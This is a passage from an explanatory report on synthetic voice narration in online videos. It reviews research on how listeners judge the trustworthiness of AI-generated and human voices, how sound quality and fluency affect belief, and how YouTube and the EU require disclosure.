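| Neylan and colleagues | at least 29 | over 7,300 | no total | synthetic |
| Ross and colleagues | 20 | 4,474 | nearly 40 million | human on five channels |
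| Tani | 20 removed | no total | over 45 million | human |

Ross and colleagues started from one channel that journalists had already exposed and searched for others with almost identical titles. That is a sensible way to find a network, but it excludes nearly every careful producer. None of the investigators reported what share of the videos in these networks contained a false claim. Jarry counted references, but only on four channels that he had chosen because they resembled Senior Secrets. His count of 60 missing references out of 65 therefore applies to those channels and not to health videos in general.

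The networks are also a tiny part of YouTube. If the 56,000 videos about Labour averaged ten minutes each, they would total about 9,300 hours, which is as much video as people upload to YouTube in 19 minutes.

The Kapwing survey comes closest to a broad sample. Its 278 channels were just under 2% of the 15,000 it examined. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 recommended videos (about 21%) were low-quality AI content. But the most popular channels aren't typical, and one new account shows only what YouTube recommended to that account. Kapwing was measuring how common such content is, and it didn't check whether the videos were accurate or had synthetic narrators.

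To measure the error rate, researchers would need a random sample of AI-narrated videos, including lessons, product guides and dubbed interviews as well as news. They would need to check the factual claims in these videos and in human-narrated videos on the same subjects. They would also need to record who wrote each script, because sorting videos by voice alone would misclassify a historian who uses a synthetic voice and a content farm that hires an actor.

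## Which voices do listeners trust?

Listeners form an impression of a narrator within a second, before they have heard enough of the script to judge it. Researchers usually measure how trustworthy and how dominant (forceful or commanding) the speaker sounds. When listeners aren't told which voices are synthetic, they rate some recent synthetic voices as trustworthy as human ones, or slightly more so. The result depends heavily on which human voices researchers compare them with.

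### Impressions within a second

Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, played 618 British listeners recordings of 100 people saying "ah", cut to between 25 and 800 milliseconds. Each listener heard only one length. Lavan then gave the agreement among their ratings a score from 0 to 1, reasoning that listeners who agree must share an idea of what a trustworthy or dominant voice sounds like.

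Listeners' agreement about dominance was already above 0.81 at 25 milliseconds, while their agreement about trustworthiness rose from 0.64 at 25 milliseconds to 0.78 at 800 milliseconds. Part of the early agreement about dominance probably comes from hearing the speaker's sex, since listeners tend to rate men as more dominant. For women's voices alone, agreement about dominance also rose gradually.

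The 25 milliseconds is the length of the sound, and listeners take longer than that to judge the voice. According to *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review of research on vocal emotion, listeners begin to process a speaker's age and gender within 100 milliseconds of the voice starting, and form impressions of trustworthiness and dominance after 350 milliseconds.

Lavan's agreement figures are for a group's average rating, and individual listeners agree much less. In a group of 30, about the size Lavan used, agreement of 0.78 for the average corresponds to only about 0.1 between two individual listeners. A producer could therefore predict roughly which voice a large audience will find more trustworthy, but not what a particular viewer will think.

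Lavan did not test whether the impressions listeners agreed on were accurate. McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014), in *How Do You Say ‘Hello’?*, likewise found that 320 listeners gave consistent personality ratings to people they had heard say only "hello", but this agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. *Judgements of a speaker’s personality are correlated across differing content* found that such impressions carry over to some extent from one piece of speech to another.

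### What makes a voice sound trustworthy

No single feature reliably makes a voice sound trustworthy. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) reviews 24 studies of human speakers and computer agents such as voice assistants. The table counts the results listed in that review, except those from two studies that measured the listeners' own spoken replies.

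| Feature | Studies | More of it sounded more trustworthy | Less of it did | No clear effect, or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, human speakers | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pitch or pitch range, computer agents | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Speed | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Loudness or its range | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity (little noise in the voice) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Length of the clip | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The findings on pitch conflict even when studies use the same recordings. McAleer and colleagues found that listeners gave higher trust ratings to men with higher voices. Other researchers made a higher and a lower version of 33 of the same "hello" recordings, and listeners asked to choose between them found the lower versions more trustworthy. What the speaker says also matters. In one study, women trusted lower-voiced men more when the words were friendly but higher-voiced men more when the words were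 antisocial, perhaps because a high voice made the men seem less threatening.

The results for speaking speed are more consistent, and listeners usually trust faster speakers more. But some of these studies changed several things at once, for example by comparing a fast, high, loud voice with a slow, low, quiet one, so speed may not explain the whole effect. In studies of health advice, listeners tended to trust slower and softer voices more.

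This research offers little support for the maker's request for "a calm older professor, low voice, unhurried". The evidence for a low voice is mixed, and most of the evidence on speed favours a quicker one. Only six of the 24 underlying studies clearly defined trust or trustworthiness, and only three scored well for the diversity of their speakers and listeners.

### Human, designed and cloned voices

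In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues compared 40 human voices with 80 ElevenLabs voices, 40 designed and 40 cloned. The human speakers were aged 18 to 33 and had read sentences aloud for a research database. Each designed voice matched one speaker's gender and accent, and each clone copied one speaker from about four minutes of recordings. Every voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows.

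Each experiment had 50 listeners living in Britain. One group heard the human and designed voices, and the other heard the human voices and the clones. Both groups rated trustworthiness and dominance before the researchers mentioned that any of the voices were AI-generated. The listeners then rated how real each voice sounded and decided whether it was human. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| | Designed voices | Human voices, same listeners | Clones | Human voices, same listeners |
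|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be human | 41% | 81% | 58% | 62% |
| Realness | 44.7 | 64.0 | 56.6 | 57.6 |
| Trustworthiness | 57.9 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| Dominance | 58.1 | 40.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |

The designed voices sounded much less human than the real ones, yet listeners rated them as more trustworthy and far more dominant. The cloned voices were about as convincing as the real ones. Listeners also rated the clones as more dominant and slightly more trustworthy than real voices, but the difference in trustworthiness was not statistically significant.

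The same human recordings passed as human 81% of the time alongside designed voices and only 62% of the time alongside clones. Lavan and colleagues therefore played all 120 voices to a third group, without the trait ratings. This time listeners judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the designed voices to be human, which confirms the main pattern. (The d′ of 2.93 that the researchers report for telling designed voices from human ones in this group looks too high, since these percentages imply about 0.9.)

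Listeners can therefore trust a voice more even when it sounds less human. Lavan and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because listeners in earlier studies usually preferred human voices. In *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020), for example, 95 adults compared human voices with those of IBM's Watson and the robot Sophia, and the human voices did better on qualities including trustworthiness. By late 2024, a synthetic voice could be fairly easy to recognise without getting lower trust ratings as a result.

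This conclusion is based on averages across all the voices and listeners. Listeners rated their trust before anyone asked whether the voices were synthetic, so the averages don't show that people trusted a particular voice while thinking it was synthetic. Most of the extra trust might have gone to the designed voices that passed as human.

The lead in trustworthiness is also small, at about 4 points (margin of error 1.5 to 6.8). The same human recordings scored 53.8 with one group and 57.1 with the other. The gap in dominance, nearly 18 points, is much harder to explain by such differences between groups.

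Several features of the experiment limit how far it applies to narrated video. Each voice spoke only one sentence, so the experiment can't show whether listeners would tire of a narrator over ten minutes. The researchers removed breaths and other noises from every recording and chose human readings without stutters or hesitations, which may have made the human voices sound less natural. They made the synthetic voices in 2024, when the design tool let users choose gender, age and accent but didn't accept a full description, and they set every designed voice to "young". The results therefore provide little evidence about how listeners would judge a voice designed in 2026 to sound like an elderly professor.

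### Why other comparisons come out differently

The designed voices probably led partly because the human speakers were reading for a database and had no particular reason to sound trustworthy. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (2025), recorded six people reading three short sentences, first in their normal tone and then while trying to sound trustworthy. They had 180 listeners in Britain rate both sets of recordings and six commercial synthetic voices. Listeners rated the synthetic voices more trustworthy than the normal readings but less trustworthy than the deliberate ones. A narrator who tries to sound trustworthy may therefore still have an advantage over software, at least over the stock voices in this test at their default settings.

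The same listeners rated White speakers as more trustworthy than Black or south Asian speakers, whether they were White, Black or south Asian themselves. The study had only one man and one woman per ethnic group among the human speakers, and the same among the synthetic ones, so a single appealing voice could have affected the result. The synthetic Black and south Asian voices also had Nigerian and Indian accents respectively, so listeners may have reacted to accent rather than ethnicity, though neither has any bearing on honesty.

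Listeners clearly preferred human voices in a study from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics. In *Attractive synthetic voices* (2025), Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri played 75 American adults eight voices, half human and half synthetic, saying "Kids are talking by the door" in four emotional tones. On a seven-point scale, listeners rated the human voices 4.28 for attractiveness and the synthetic ones 3.45. They were also more eager to interact with the human speakers (4.10 versus 3.49). Ratings varied widely between listeners, and cheerful voices of both kinds scored higher than sad or angry ones.

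This doesn't contradict Lavan and colleagues' result, because Bruder and colleagues didn't ask about trust. Their human speakers were also actors, and their synthetic voices dated from December 2022. Listeners still recognised only 55% of the synthetic clips as synthetic, so the voices often passed for human despite being less attractive.

In their Chinese study, *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025) had 40 listeners rate eight speakers and their clones on 16 scales, this time including trustworthiness. Human voices again did better, scoring higher on most of the scales. The clones came from Huawei's voice assistant, so the difference from Lavan and colleagues' findings may reflect the software, the language or both.

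Every speaker and clone made the same statements about geography and trivia in both a confident and a doubtful tone. The confident tone improved ratings of both human and cloned voices, and the clones gained more on the social scales. A producer may therefore be able to improve the audience's impression of a narrator by asking for a confident reading.

The most recent comparison, from the radio industry, found almost no difference between human and AI voices. Crowd React Media, an audience research company, surveyed 1,326 weekly listeners aged 18 to 45 in May and June 2026, as reported in Radio Ink's *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air*. Half heard a professional voice actor read two short scripts, a promotion for a gas card giveaway and a Mother's Day reminder, and half heard AI versions. Among those who heard the actor, 59% thought the voice was human, compared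 with 55% of those who heard AI. Ratings for credibility, authenticity and likability were within a few percentage points of each other. The only significant difference was that 33% found the human version funny, compared with 26% for the AI version.

With about 660 people in each group, the survey could have failed to detect differences of up to about five points, but it would probably have detected a large loss of credibility. It used one voice actor and two very short scripts, and a giveaway promotion requires little trust from listeners. Still, the results suggest that a good synthetic voice in 2026 can match a professional's, at least for a few seconds.

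A study using somewhat longer clips found similar results. Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025), in *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, played 93 people in Germany 30-second extracts from mindfulness exercises. Listeners were as willing to use a service with ElevenLabs voices as one with a professional actress, but older Google voices did much worse. The researchers measured acceptance and eeriness, not trust.

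These studies suggest that current synthetic voices can make roughly as good a first impression as competent human readers, but that weaker or older ones still do worse. The studies don't support a general rule that people trust synthetic voices either more or less than human ones.

### Voices like the listener's own

People also tend to trust voices that resemble their own. In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) recorded German volunteers and used speaker embeddings to measure how closely each volunteer's voice resembled those of 100 other people of the same gender. The volunteers then rated the trustworthiness and likability of those 100 voices, without hearing their own. Ratings were higher for voices more similar to the listener's, especially at the highest levels of similarity.

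For a typical listener, the correlation between similarity and trustworthiness was 0.16, so similarity accounted for about 3% of the variation in that person's ratings. When Jaggy and colleagues averaged the ratings within ten bands of similarity, it accounted for 96%, but only because averaging removes most of the differences between individual voices and listeners. They also found that how average a voice sounded had almost no effect on trust, although people often prefer average-looking faces.

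The recordings were all of real people. For clones, the effect may depend on whose voice is copied. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) tested clones of the listener, a friend and a stranger. According to Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated strangers' clones as warmer and more competent than the original recordings, but favoured clones of themselves or a friend only to the extent that the clones sounded like the real person.

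One narrator can't sound like every viewer, but a producer can choose an accent that most of the audience shares. One study in Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' review found that people preferred a computer agent with their own accent, regardless of its expertise. Software could in principle give each viewer a narrator who sounds like them, but it would need a recording of every viewer, and the measured effect is small.

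### From a trustworthy voice to a believed claim

Rating a voice as trustworthy is different from believing what it says. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness, the qualities such as honesty and competence that we attribute to someone, from trust, the willingness to rely on that person. Accepting a particular claim is a further step that also depends on what the listener already knows and on the evidence offered. A viewer might find the narrator of the peasant video trustworthy and still reject the claim that whole villages slept through the winter.

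Participants in the listening tests described here heard little or nothing they might disbelieve. Lavan and colleagues used sentences explaining what a rainbow is, and Bruder and colleagues used a sentence about children by a door. Chen, Pell and Jiang used factual statements, but their listeners rated the speaker rather than the truth of the statements.

Two studies in the review came closer to measuring reliance by using investment tasks, in which people show trust through their decisions instead of a rating. The speakers were British women, and listeners put more trust in those who spoke faster and at a higher pitch. But a decision to invest with someone doesn't show which of that person's statements the investor believes. To measure how a voice affects belief, researchers would need to have different voices read the same true and false statements, then ask listeners which statements they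 believe.

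## Does smoother narration make unreliable videos harder to judge?

Few viewers check a video's claims one by one, so many may go by how professional it sounds. The claim that smoother narration makes unreliable videos harder to judge rests on an argument about this shortcut:

1. Polished narration used to cost money or effort, so it was more common in videos made with care.
2. Viewers came to treat polish as a sign that a video was reliable.
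3. Synthetic speech now gives careless videos the same polish for less than a dollar.
4. Polish therefore no longer helps viewers tell reliable videos from unreliable ones.

There is good evidence that poor sound makes people trust a speaker less, and that careless producers can now use smooth narration. There is much less evidence that polish was ever a good guide to accuracy. None of the studies described here measured whether smooth narration makes viewers worse at telling true scripts from false ones.

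### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that half the videos on a subject are careful and half are careless, and that 80% of the careful ones sound polished but only 20% of the careless ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a polished video is careful:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80

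Hearing polished narration should raise a viewer's estimate from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that cheap synthetic voices raise the share of careless videos that sound polished to 75%:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.52

Polished narration now raises the estimate by only two percentage points. Rough narration has also become less informative, since the chance that a rough-sounding video is careful has risen from 20% to 44%. Someone who believed every polished video and dismissed every rough one would have judged 80% of videos correctly before the change and 52.5% afterwards.

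This makes it harder to tell reliable videos from unreliable ones, but it doesn't necessarily make viewers trust videos more overall. A viewer who knows that polish is now easy to produce will estimate a 52% chance that a polished video is careful and a 44% chance that a rough one is. Her average across all the videos is still 50%, which is correct because half of them are careful. A viewer who hasn't noticed the change will still estimate 80% for polished videos and 20% for rough ones. His average rises to 66.5% because 77.5% of the videos now sound polished.

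A smooth voice could also make viewers more trusting without making them worse at telling true claims from false ones. If it made every claim seem slightly more believable, viewers would accept more of both. That would still do harm if most of the videos they watched were false.

In the example, careful and careless videos are equally common, but cheap production probably increases the number of careless ones. If there were four careless videos for every careful one, a polished video would have a 50% chance of being careful under the old figures and a 21% chance under the new ones. Viewers would then need to become more sceptical of all videos, however they sound.

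### Was polish ever a good guide?

Nobody seems to have measured how closely production quality and accuracy went together before synthetic speech became cheap. They were plausibly linked, because a producer who had to pay $600 for a narrator had a reason to finish the script first, and an organisation that could afford a studio could probably afford a researcher.

But plenty of polished material was made without care. Advertisers have always hired good voices, and content farms were already paying actors to read copied political articles in 2020. Careful work has also often sounded terrible. Scientists who speak at conferences, for example, usually have no control over the microphone. *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear* (Gersema, 2018) reports that the psychologist Norbert Schwarz began studying sound quality after finding poor recordings of his own talks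 online.

A more general link between truth and ease of understanding has better support. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that the two often go together, so people learn to use ease as a marker of truth. A coherent account is easier to follow than a contradictory one, and a widely accepted fact is easier to take in because people have met it before. But these reasons apply to what a narrator says and have little to do with the quality of the voice.

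If polished narration was already a weak sign of a careful video, viewers lose less when cheap synthetic speech makes it common. Suppose that 60% of careful videos and 50% of careless ones used to sound polished. A viewer who thought a video was equally likely to be careful or careless would then have raised the chance that it was careful only to about 55% after hearing polished narration. Synthetic speech could remove at most those five points. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much more often careful videos used to sound polished than careless ones, and nobody seems to have that figure.

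### Why easy listening can feel like truth

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in, regardless of its content. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) reviews decades of research on its effects. Clear print, clear sound, simple wording and familiar ideas all increase fluency. People notice that something feels easy or difficult, but they are poor at working out why and often attribute the feeling to the content.

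Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in dark or light blue on a white background. People were more likely to judge the same statement true when it was in dark blue, which was easier to read. Other researchers found similar effects for sayings that rhyme and for speakers whose accents are easy to understand.

Fluency, the ease with which people process information, can make them more willing to accept either a claim or its opposite. Newman and colleagues asked some people whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others whether he was dead. Adding a photograph of Cave made both groups more likely to say yes, although it wasn't evidence either way. If smooth narration works like the photograph, it should raise belief in both true and false scripts. Viewers would then be more trusting, but that alone wouldn't make them worse at telling true scripts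 from false ones.

Schwarz explains that the effect disappears when people attribute the feeling of ease or difficulty to something irrelevant. For example, readers who realise that a text is difficult only because of its font stop holding the difficulty against the content. Viewers who think a voice sounds good because software made it might discount its smoothness in the same way, but this is a guess, because the studies were about difficulty and not suspicious ease.

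Fluency also matters more when it changes from one item to the next. A smooth narrator stands out after a rough one, but if every video in a feed has a smooth narrator, viewers may stop noticing. As good synthetic voices spread, each one could therefore give less of an advantage.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) report in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* that the effect of fluency depends on whether its source matches what people are judging. A pleasant voice might therefore improve a viewer's opinion of the narration more than it increases their belief in its claims.

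### What poor sound does to a speaker

The most direct evidence on sound comes from *Good Sound, Good Research* (Newman and Schwarz, 2018). They took two conference talks from YouTube, one on engineering and one on physics, and made versions of each with good and poor audio. The clips lasted two or three minutes. Each of the 97 participants saw one talk with good audio and the other with poor audio. According to Gersema, people who heard the poor audio thought the talk was worse, the speaker less intelligent and likeable, and the research less important, even though the words were identical.

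A second experiment, with 99 other people, used radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist and produced the same pattern. According to Lab Manager's *What Makes Someone Believe or Reject Science?*, poor sound still lowered the ratings even though participants also heard the scientists' credentials this time.

Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021) extended this work to witnesses in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, which reports three experiments with 593 people in total. In one experiment, participants heard two boys describe a trip to the cinema and a visit to the doctor, with an echo added to one boy's recording. They rated the clearer witness 4.07 out of 5 for credibility, reliability and trustworthiness, and the other 3.72.

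Another of the experiments came closer to measuring belief. Participants read a summary of a trial about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, then rated the driver's guilt. Next, they heard two witnesses, one with good audio and one with poor audio, disagree about how far away the car had been, and they rated guilt again. Their ratings moved towards the account of the witness with good audio, although most of the shift came when that was the defence witness. The analysis included only the 118 people who could correctly repeat both distances, so mishearing them can't explain the result.

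Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* describes experiments in which Robert Walter-Terrill, Joan Danielle Ongchoco and Brian Scholl played short scripts to more than 5,100 people. Some heard clear recordings, and others heard the same words with the tinny sound of a cheap laptop microphone. The tinny voices seemed less credible, intelligent and employable to listeners, whether they were human or synthetic.

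*Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) describes one of these experiments, which used a voice from Amazon's Polly as a job applicant. Each of the 1,200 listeners heard either a clear or a tinny version, and the clear group rated the applicant 0.43 standard deviations higher. This means a random listener from the clear group would rate the applicant higher than a random listener from the tinny group about 62% of the time. With a human voice, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations.

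These experiments are relevant to narrated video because synthetic speech needs no microphone. A content farm can use it to avoid the penalty for bad sound, but so can a historian who would otherwise record in an echoing kitchen. It can also help an expert whose accent her audience finds difficult. Synthetic narration can therefore keep a careful video from being judged unfairly, as well as give a careless one an advantage it hasn't earned.

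### From poor to good, and from good to better

The poor recordings in these studies were much worse than most narration on YouTube. Bild and colleagues' listeners rated the echoing witness 2.01 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.07 for the clear one. Synthetic voices were already easy to understand several years ago and have since improved mostly in how natural and expressive they sound.

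Improving sound quality beyond a medium level may not add much trust. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, tested this with 27 AI-generated avatars, each speaking in a synthetic voice for about half a minute. The 299 participants imagined hiring a sales manager and rated each avatar as an applicant from 0 to 100. Ratings were 6.4 points lower with low-quality sound than with high-quality sound, but ratings for medium and high quality did not differ significantly.

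This suggests that the benefit of clear sound levels off once a voice is good enough. But the medium and best versions had the same melody and rhythm and differed only in technical quality, so the study doesn't show whether people trust an expressive narrator more than an equally clear but flat one. Earlier comparisons of human and synthetic voices suggest that current synthetic voices make about as good a first impression as competent human readers. A careless producer can therefore probably match a careful one, but not gain a large advantage.

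All these studies also measured opinions of a speaker or the weight given to one witness. Voice researcher Nadine Lavan told Scientific American that real hiring decisions have higher stakes and involve more complex trade-offs than a rating on a scale. A viewer deciding whether to follow a video's medical advice faces a similar decision, though someone half listening to a history video may well not.

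### Would rougher narration make people more careful?

Smooth narration could make viewers worse at spotting errors if it made them less attentive. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Song and Schwarz found that people were more likely to notice the mistake when the question was in a hard-to-read font.

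The groups in that experiment were very small. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)* reports that the trick originally fooled 15 of 17 people who saw the easy font and 8 of 15 who saw the difficult one. A related finding, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve misleading maths problems, has not held up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts and found no effect.

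Bild and colleagues found the opposite effect for speech. In their remaining experiment, people heard a boy's testimony in good or poor sound, then sorted 20 statements into those that matched the testimony and those that didn't. After good sound, they recognised 72% of the correct statements and wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect ones, compared with 66% and 38% after poor sound. These averages imply a d′, a measure of how well people told correct statements from incorrect ones, of about 1.05 for good sound and 0.72 for poor sound.

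The participants were judging what the boy had said and could not know whether it was true. But a viewer has to remember a claim correctly to check it, and clear narration helps with that. Poor audio may make viewers trust the narrator less, but it also leaves them with a poorer idea of what he claimed, so it is unlikely to protect them from a false script.

Hesitation is more likely to be a useful kind of roughness. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, Fazio and Watson found that hesitations affected whether listeners judged a sentence true. Their second experiment suggested that this may happen because listeners reason about the speaker, not because the sentence is harder to process. A listener could sensibly take an "um" before a date as a sign that the speaker isn't sure of it.

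Synthetic narration removes that information, but most scripted narration by people does too. The loss is therefore greatest when software replaces someone who would have spoken without a script about a subject they knew.

### Synthetic voices and faces in a lesson

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, published in March 2026, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues tested synthetic media in a video of realistic length. They ran three preregistered online experiments with American adults, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The video was a lesson about viruses in which an actor spoke to the camera, and the full version lasted about seven and a half minutes.

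The first two experiments used ordinary distortions and no AI. Adding a ghostly double image to the picture lowered the lesson's credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Viewers also found the distorted version harder to take in, which is consistent with the fluency account. Adding a mild echo to the speech had no significant effect on credibility, unlike in Newman and Schwarz's experiments. This may be because each participant in this study saw only one version and had no better recording to compare it with. Each group also had only about 90 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

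In the third experiment, Wegmann and colleagues replaced the actor's face, voice or both with synthetic versions. After exclusions, 365 people remained. The researchers measured credibility by averaging ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the lesson was.

| Version of the lesson | Credibility (1–7) | Viewers who thought someone had digitally altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 6.18 | 14% |
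| Synthetic voice only | no significant difference from original | 32% |
| Synthetic face only | no significant difference from original | 42% |
| Synthetic face and voice | 5.64 | 54% |

Only the combination of a synthetic face and voice lowered credibility significantly. Even then, the average credibility rating was well above the midpoint of the scale, so most viewers still found the lesson believable. Viewers also learned as much from the synthetic versions as from the original.

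Fluency didn't explain the result, since viewers found all four versions about equally easy to take in. However, ease was measured with a single slider that most people moved close to one end or the other, so it could have missed a subtle difference. Viewers who suspected an alteration did rate the lesson as less credible, with a correlation of −0.40. That correlation can't show whether suspicion lowered their trust or whether finding the lesson unconvincing made them readier to say that someone had altered it.

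If suspicion is what matters, better synthetic speech would help careless producers mainly by removing the flaws that make viewers wary. Some of those flaws are useful evidence: when a narrator breaks off into a long "FEEEE", viewers have good reason to think that nobody listened to the recording before uploading it, and perhaps that nobody checked the script either. A more reliable TTS program removes that clue without making producers check their work more carefully. In Wegmann and colleagues' experiment, though, the lesson was accurate, so viewers' suspicion misled them.

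The finding on synthetic narration alone comes from one lesson with one presenter, in videos that Wegmann and colleagues made in 2023 with tools that are now well out of date. They made the synthetic voice by voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording but keeps the actor's delivery, including every stress and pause. The experiment therefore tested whether viewers object to a slightly artificial tone, and provides no evidence about text-to-speech programs, which must generate the delivery from a script. A current program might do better because its sound is cleaner, or worse because it stresses the wrong words.

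### AI audio in political messages

People may trust synthetic audio more than other synthetic media because it gives them fewer visible faults to notice. In *Sounding Trustworthy*, Shakeeb and Conrad (2025) presented AI-generated political messages to 150 people online, as audio, video or still images at different levels of realism. Participants found the audio more trustworthy than the video or images, and the less realistic material made them sceptical. The study also examined whether people were willing to follow the messages' political recommendations, which is closer to a practical decision than rating a voice.

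The result fits Wegmann and colleagues' finding that a synthetic face aroused more suspicion than a synthetic voice. It also suggests that narration over stock footage, the format of many AI-produced videos, may avoid some of the distrust that an artificial presenter attracts. But the study compared kinds of AI content with each other, so it doesn't show that people trust AI audio more than a human recording. It also doesn't show whether participants trusted accurate messages more than inaccurate ones.

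### What else viewers can go by

Viewers can also judge a video by recognising the channel, drawing on what they know about the subject, reading the comments or looking for the same claim elsewhere. If they rely mostly on these, they lose little when polish no longer helps them judge reliability.

Source checks can be added to the invented example. Suppose that 70% of careful videos and 20% of careless ones cite sources that exist and support the script, however polished they sound. When polish was still a good guide, a polished video that passed this check had a 93% chance of being careful. Once polish is easy to produce, the chance falls to 79%. That is a drop of 14 percentage points for a viewer who checks sources, compared with 28 for one who relies on polish alone.

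Such checks take effort, though, and how easy a message feels can also affect them. Schwarz lists five things people consider when judging a claim: whether others believe it, whether it fits with what they know, whether it is coherent, whether evidence supports it, and whether the source is credible. People can examine each carefully or go by how familiar and easy the claim feels.

The shortcut can fail when one person repeats the same view. In an experiment, Weaver and colleagues had people watch a group discussion and estimate how widely others shared an opinion. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%, and those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72%. Those who heard one person say it three times estimated 67%, almost as high. A network of channels that repeats a false story in several synthetic voices could exploit this effect, because even a viewer who remembers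 that all the channels sound alike may come away thinking the story is common knowledge.

The sound experiments also show that extra information doesn't cancel the effect of sound quality. Poor sound lowered ratings of scientists even when people had heard their credentials, and it changed how jurors in a mock trial used evidence even after they had read about the case. The written case summary still strongly shaped the final verdicts, and sound shifted them by a smaller amount.

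Knowing the subject probably protects viewers from being swayed by smooth narration more than knowing the source does. Wegmann and colleagues chose an unfamiliar topic so that viewers couldn't compare the lesson with what they already knew, and they cite research showing that people rely more on fluency when they know less. A viewer who has grown vegetables will notice bad advice about tomatoes in any voice. The same person may have only the delivery to go by when a narrator explains medieval land law, and people often choose explainer videos because they don't know the subject.

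### The missing experiment

Newman and Schwarz, Wegmann and colleagues, and the other researchers kept the words the same and changed how they sounded. That is the right way to measure how delivery affects trust, but it can't show whether smoother narration makes people worse at telling true scripts from false ones. Testing that would require presenting both true and false scripts with both rough and smooth narration, which none of these studies did.

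A suitable experiment would use pairs of scripts on subjects most people know little about. Both scripts in a pair would have the same length and style, but one would be accurate and the other would contain, say, six false statements. Each script would have a rough and a smooth narration. Participants would watch one version from each pair, without any mention of AI, and then say which of its claims they believed.

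The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented figures for the share of claims that viewers believe. The gap is the difference between the shares for true and false claims.

| Outcome | True claims, rough → smooth | False claims, rough → smooth | Gap, rough → smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness raises trust in everything | 70% → 80% | 30% → 40% | 40 → 40 points |
| Smoothness hides errors | 70% → 70% | 30% → 45% | 40 → 25 points |
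| Clear narration helps viewers notice errors | 70% → 80% | 30% → 20% | 40 → 60 points |

Based on research on fluency, the top row is the most likely. The memory results from the mock courtroom give some reason to expect the bottom row. Only the middle row would show that smooth narration itself interferes with judgment.

The experiment would need at least two kinds of rough narration, a person recorded on a bad microphone and a clear but robotic voice, because the first may be hard to hear while the second may arouse suspicion. It would also need many scripts and several voices, so that one unusually convincing narrator couldn't determine the result.

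This design would not test the original argument's claim that polish used to be a useful guide to accuracy and has stopped being one. Giving true and false scripts the same mix of rough and smooth narration makes polish useless as a guide from the start. To test the claim, researchers could show one group a feed in which 80% of the accurate scripts and 20% of the inaccurate ones have smooth narration, and another group a feed in which those shares are 80% and 75%.

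If viewers rely on polish, the second group should make more mistakes. Giving participants feedback on some of the videos would show whether they learn to ignore polish once it stops helping, and how long that takes. Some participants should also be able to pause a video and look things up, as they could at home, because a smooth voice may do most of its harm by making people feel they don't need to check.

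## When must a synthetic voice be disclosed?

Suppose the video about medieval peasants has a designed voice that copies nobody, a script written by a language model, and ordinary stock footage. On YouTube, the maker probably doesn't have to disclose any of this. In the European Union, the company behind the voice software must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, but whether the maker must also tell viewers depends on how broadly the courts read "deep fake". China requires a label. Most other rules apply to content that resembles a real person, place or event, and an original voice is a borderline case under them.

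### YouTube's rule

YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in March 2024. One example in YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* was "synthetically generating a person's voice to narrate a video". It was listed under using a realistic person's likeness, so it probably meant imitating somebody, but a creator could have read it as covering all synthetic narration. YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, was clearer. As late as April 2026, it told creators to disclose a clone of someone else's voice in a voiceover or dub, but not a clone of their own.

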